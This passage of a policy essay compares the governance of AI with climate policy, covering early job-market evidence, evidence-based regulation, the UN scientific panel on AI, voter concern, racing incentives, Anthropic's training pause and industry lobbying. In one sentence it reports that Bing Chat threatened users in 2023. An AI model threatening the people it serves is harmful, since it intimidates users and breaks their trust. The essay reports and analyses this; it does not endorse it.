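Climate scientists solved a similar problem by looking for a pattern of warming that only CO2 would produce. In the job market, high interest rates should make companies hire fewer people of all kinds, whereas AI should mostly hurt beginners whose tasks it can do.

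Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found roughly the second pattern in American payroll records. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated in jobs where AI replaces work instead of assisting with it. They controlled for shocks that hit a whole firm, which makes interest rates a weaker explanation. Leaving out technology companies did not change the result. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that new graduates in the most exposed subjects were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first and earned 13% less.

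Other researchers have found no clear effect of AI on employment. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) expected the summer of 2026 to be the first when an effect might appear. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*. The investment bank Goldman Sachs thinks a wave of AI layoffs has only been delayed, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, but a prediction is hard to test if its date can always be pushed back a year.

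Some of these results are more compatible than they seem. A graduate who trained as an analyst but ends up waiting tables counts as employed, and the Census paper attributes part of the fall in earnings to graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. Hidden unemployment is a weaker explanation, because Fairlie and Wu also counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking, and still found no significant increase.

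AI has probably reduced the hiring of beginners in some occupations, but there is no good evidence yet that it has reduced employment overall. The detection of climate change was at a similar stage in 1990. Even a firm answer about employment would cover only one of several sources of people's influence.

### Should governments wait for better evidence?

In 2024 California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required the developers of the most powerful AI models to take safety precautions. He wanted rules that followed "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) responds that a government that waits for strong evidence may make it harder to get.

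They argue in part that companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies also have a reason not to write their worries down, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure, which is a particular problem for harms as diffuse as a loss of influence.

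Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules, like a ban on a food ingredient, limit what developers may do with AI. Process rules, like a requirement for nutrition labels, govern how they do it. They argue that poor understanding can be a fair reason to postpone substantive rules, but is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because process rules produce information. They list 15 process rules, including registration of powerful models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one.

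The case for waiting to regulate AI has some merit. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of disaster from advanced AI without past cases to learn from. Early rules can also become outdated. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, cites a 1984 American computer crime law that, read literally, could have sent people to jail for sharing a password with their spouse. Regulators who act early know little about AI, but if they wait, the technology becomes much harder to change.

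Casper and colleagues show how familiar the argument for waiting is by comparing recent statements about AI with a 1965 defence of tobacco and a 1990 article in which Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain for drastic action. The resemblance is striking but proves little, because whether doubt is reasonable depends on the evidence available at the time. Doubt about the effects of CO2 was reasonable in 1965 and much less so after 1979, when Charney's report estimated that doubling CO2 would warm the planet by about 3 °C. Kulveit and colleagues argue that proof of disempowerment might come late, but they have no comparable estimate.

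That makes the case for process rules strong, but the case for strict limits is weaker on these grounds alone. Some people who want better evidence might accept this. A group of 17 researchers whom Casper and colleagues criticise asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues found the group's proposals too vague, and noted that five of the 17 had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect.

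Keeling's measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa were another cheap precaution of this kind. They did not commit any government to cutting emissions, but the later case for cuts depended on them.

### An IPCC for AI?

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence that August. According to Minkara of the United Nations Information Center in Washington, its 40 members come from universities, companies, governments and other organisations, and began three-year terms in February 2026. Like the IPCC, the panel assesses the science and does not tell governments what to do.

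The main difference is that governments belong to the IPCC and approve its summaries, whereas the AI panel consists of individual experts. The AI panel can write more freely than the IPCC could in Madrid, and it has to report every year instead of every five to seven. But governments will find the AI panel easier to ignore. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members, though 117 countries voted in favour.

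The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, less than five months after its members started. The panel warned that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, "it may be too late to act on it", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In 1979, Verner Suomi wrote much the same about the climate. The report covers many subjects, including democracy and personal autonomy, so it addresses parts of the disempowerment problem but is not specifically about it.

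The UN's AI panel may also overlook some risks. A July 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) restricted the panel to non-military uses, which would leave out automated armies, one way states might stop needing people. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleges that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the companies it assesses. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies decline if they lose the balance between scientific credibility and political support. A dispute about funding could reduce both the panel's credibility and its political support.

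Governments waited eleven years after Charney's report for an international climate assessment. The AI panel's first report came about a year and a half after Kulveit and colleagues published their argument, though not in response to it.

### What worries voters

The public has already noticed AI. The polling centre AP-NORC titled its October 2026 survey of Americans *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37% in 2021.

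People have started to vote on it too. On 3 November 2026, communities in ten states voted on 41 local ballot measures about data centres, which house the computers that AI runs on. Voters sided against the data centres almost every time, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

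These voters worried mostly about electricity bills, water and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). In the congressional elections on the same day, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, bills and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale. Loss of human control over the economy or the state was not a major theme.

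The motive matters because companies could satisfy many of these voters without giving people more influence. If a company built its own power station and paid the town generously, local opposition might fade while AI went on replacing people elsewhere. Concern about jobs is closer to concern about disempowerment, although a government could calm the public with monthly payments without protecting their jobs.

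*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes something similar on a larger scale, in a speculative scenario about 2049. In it, governments rush from one visible crisis to the next with emergency relief, and nobody attends to the slow erosion of people's economic role. Climate policy had a related problem, because voters reacted to petrol prices much faster than to a gradual rise in temperature.

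### Fewer players and a bigger prize

Billions of people burn fossil fuels, but a few companies decide what the most advanced AI models can do and when to release them. As Chesterman points out, much of the power over AI governance therefore lies outside governments. The supply of chips is even more concentrated, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that manufacturers need for the most advanced ones. In this respect AI looks more like CFCs than like CO2, and the small number of CFC producers helped the ozone treaty.

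Small groups can also negotiate faster. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to reach a 38% cut. But a few states have much more at stake in AI than the rest, and companies know much more about it than governments do. Cihon and colleagues say that talks about a new technology tend to go badly under either condition.

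The reward for breaking an agreement is the bigger obstacle. In the ten-country climate example, a country saves $40 by leaving the cuts to others, no matter how many of them make cuts. Now suppose ten AI companies share a $100 market, and customers buy only from companies that keep improving their models.

- If all ten pause together, each keeps its $10.
- If nine pause and one continues, that one takes the whole $100.
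- If five others continue, a company that joins them gets about $17, and one that pauses gets nothing.

In this example, a company always gains by breaking the agreement, and it gains most when all the others keep it. The example exaggerates, since real customers would not all switch at once, but it shows why trust among the other companies does not remove the temptation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) says that such races and failures to coordinate make all the other risks of AI worse.

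States compete over AI partly for military power. Burning coal that Americans had given up made China a greater threat to the United States only indirectly, by making it richer. A lead in AI could be a direct military advantage, so each government has reason to fear the other's progress even if it would prefer that both slowed down. Cihon and colleagues note that the leading AI powers have also resisted international rules on landmines and cyberwarfare.

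AI diplomacy so far gives little reason for optimism. In 2023, governments met in Britain for a summit on AI safety. By 2025, "safety" was gone from the summit's name, and Britain and the United States had renamed their AI safety institutes. Nearly every country is a member of the Paris Agreement, but according to a United Nations count that Chesterman cites, only seven countries had joined all seven of the main international AI initiatives by 2024, and about a hundred had joined none.

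Compliance is also harder to check for AI. Almost all the carbon in fuel ends up as CO2, so an inspector can estimate a country's emissions from its coal, oil and gas statistics. Large data centres are easy to see and use a lot of electricity, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether the computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Better methods can also produce a more capable model from the same number of chips.

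There is not even agreement on how to measure AI ability. In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Measurements of CO2 emissions can't be gamed in quite the same way.

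### Six weeks or three days?

Anthropic has tried acting alone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and alignment (getting a model to do what people intend). The company is also withholding new frontier models from general release until it has better filters against misuse.

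Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, about 5 to 7% of the six weeks.

A pause can have little effect because rivals can catch up during it. If the leading company pauses while its nearest rival carries on, the world's most advanced AI is delayed by the length of the pause or the length of the company's lead, whichever is shorter. A company in second place has no lead, so its pause causes no delay. If the leader is one week ahead, a six-week pause and a six-month pause both cause a delay of one week.

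Acting alone works better on climate than on AI. A country that cuts its emissions pays more than its own share of the benefit is worth, but the world still benefits even if no other country acts, though less if some emissions shift abroad. If a country acts alone on AI, its rivals can wipe out most of the benefit by continuing as before.

The estimate of two or three days doesn't capture everything Anthropic achieved. Amodei wanted time for safety work, and six weeks of better security could be worth having even if rivals kept to their schedules. The estimate also comes from a model of AI progress and covers only the direct effect. Other laboratories might follow Anthropic's example, as governments seem to have followed each other's with climate laws. OpenAI published its proposal for limits on the same day as Amodei's announcement, but no other laboratory had announced a matching delay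 by early December. Anthropic had also kept its smaller-scale research going, so it gave up less by pausing, but the pause had less effect.

### What did the AI industry get for its money?

AI companies have taken up lobbying quickly. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on lobbying the US government in 2024, almost seven times as much as the year before. Meta, which also lobbies on many other issues, spent about $24 million. Both sums are small compared with the $362 million that American organisations spent on climate lobbying in 2009.

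The companies and their investors have put much more into elections. Leading the Future, a campaign fund that favours light regulation, raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Brockman. Meta set aside about $65 million for state races. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI rules.

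*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that the industry's campaign groups did badly in the November 2026 elections and that groups favouring safety rules did well. It argues that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

Large technology companies wanted a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In 1997, by contrast, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for the fossil fuel lobby's position. Lobbyists who lose in Congress can still win elsewhere, though. Five months after the AI vote, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

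The election is weak evidence that the AI industry's political spending doesn't work. Democrats won both houses by wide margins, so some of the industry's candidates probably lost for reasons unrelated to AI. Transformer doubts that AI decided many races outside a few local ones.

The AI industry also faces organised opponents that fossil fuel companies did not have. Coal miners and their employers both wanted to keep burning coal, but many workers today want to keep jobs that AI companies want to automate. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI. American dockworkers secured a contract that rules out fully automated port machinery. By protecting their present jobs, these workers are slowing the harm from AI rather than the response to it.

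This advantage may not last. A union has less to bargain with once its members are easy to replace. Much of fossil fuel companies' power came from everybody needing their product. If offices, hospitals and pension funds come to depend on AI in the same way, the AI industry will have many more allies than it had in 2026, and perhaps much more money.

### Are the laboratories' promises different?

Chesterman writes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals in practice. Oil companies have behaved similarly. ExxonMobil said for years that it supported a carbon tax. In 2021, one of its lobbyists told an undercover Greenpeace reporter that this was a useful talking point because no such tax would ever pass. The company's chief executive rejected his remarks. BP promised in 2020 to cut its oil and gas production by 40% within a decade, but weakened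 the target in 2023, when prices were high, and dropped it in 2025.

There is good reason to expect the same of AI companies' promises. No law requires the companies to follow their own proposals for limits, and Brockman has signed one such proposal while helping to fund a campaign against strict regulation. In a 2025 safety index reproduced by Grey and Segerie, no company scored above a D for its preparations against existential risks.

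But the AI laboratories differ from the oil companies in some ways. Exxon's leaders played down a danger that their own scientists had forecast, whereas Altman and Amodei talk about the dangers of AI in public. Anthropic is also giving something up now by delaying, while BP's target was ten years away. And Anthropic has supported at least one specific law, a California bill it endorsed in September 2025 that now requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

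A leading AI company might also support limits because they would help its business, as DuPont did with CFCs. Limits on AI could help it by stopping rivals from catching up. Such limits could still be useful, but the company's commercial motive would be a reason for governments, not companies, to write them.

The best test is whether an AI company keeps supporting a rule after it learns what the rule will cost. Publishing a safety plan costs a company little. A binding limit that kept a finished, profitable model off the market would be much more like closing a coal mine, and no AI company has yet had to accept one.

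### How likely is each cause to recur?

The judgements below concern a gradual loss of influence to AI, not every risk from the technology.

| Cause | Likely to recur? | Main reason | Evidence that would change the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow recognition | Partly | Voters and the United Nations took notice early, but mostly of jobs, bills and other harms. Nobody can yet measure lost influence. | Less likely if researchers agree on a measure and track it for several years. More likely if public concern fades once electricity bills fall. |
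| Collective-action problem | Likely | There are few players, but each gains by racing ahead, one company's pause buys little time, and inspectors can't easily check compliance. | Less likely if the United States and China accept limits that outsiders can verify, and keep to them when one of them could pull ahead. |
| Incumbent resistance | Partly | The industry spends heavily, but it lost important votes in 2025 and 2026, its companies disagree, and many workers oppose it. | More likely if the new Congress fails to pass popular AI rules after heavy lobbying. Less likely if leading companies back a binding law that costs them sales. |
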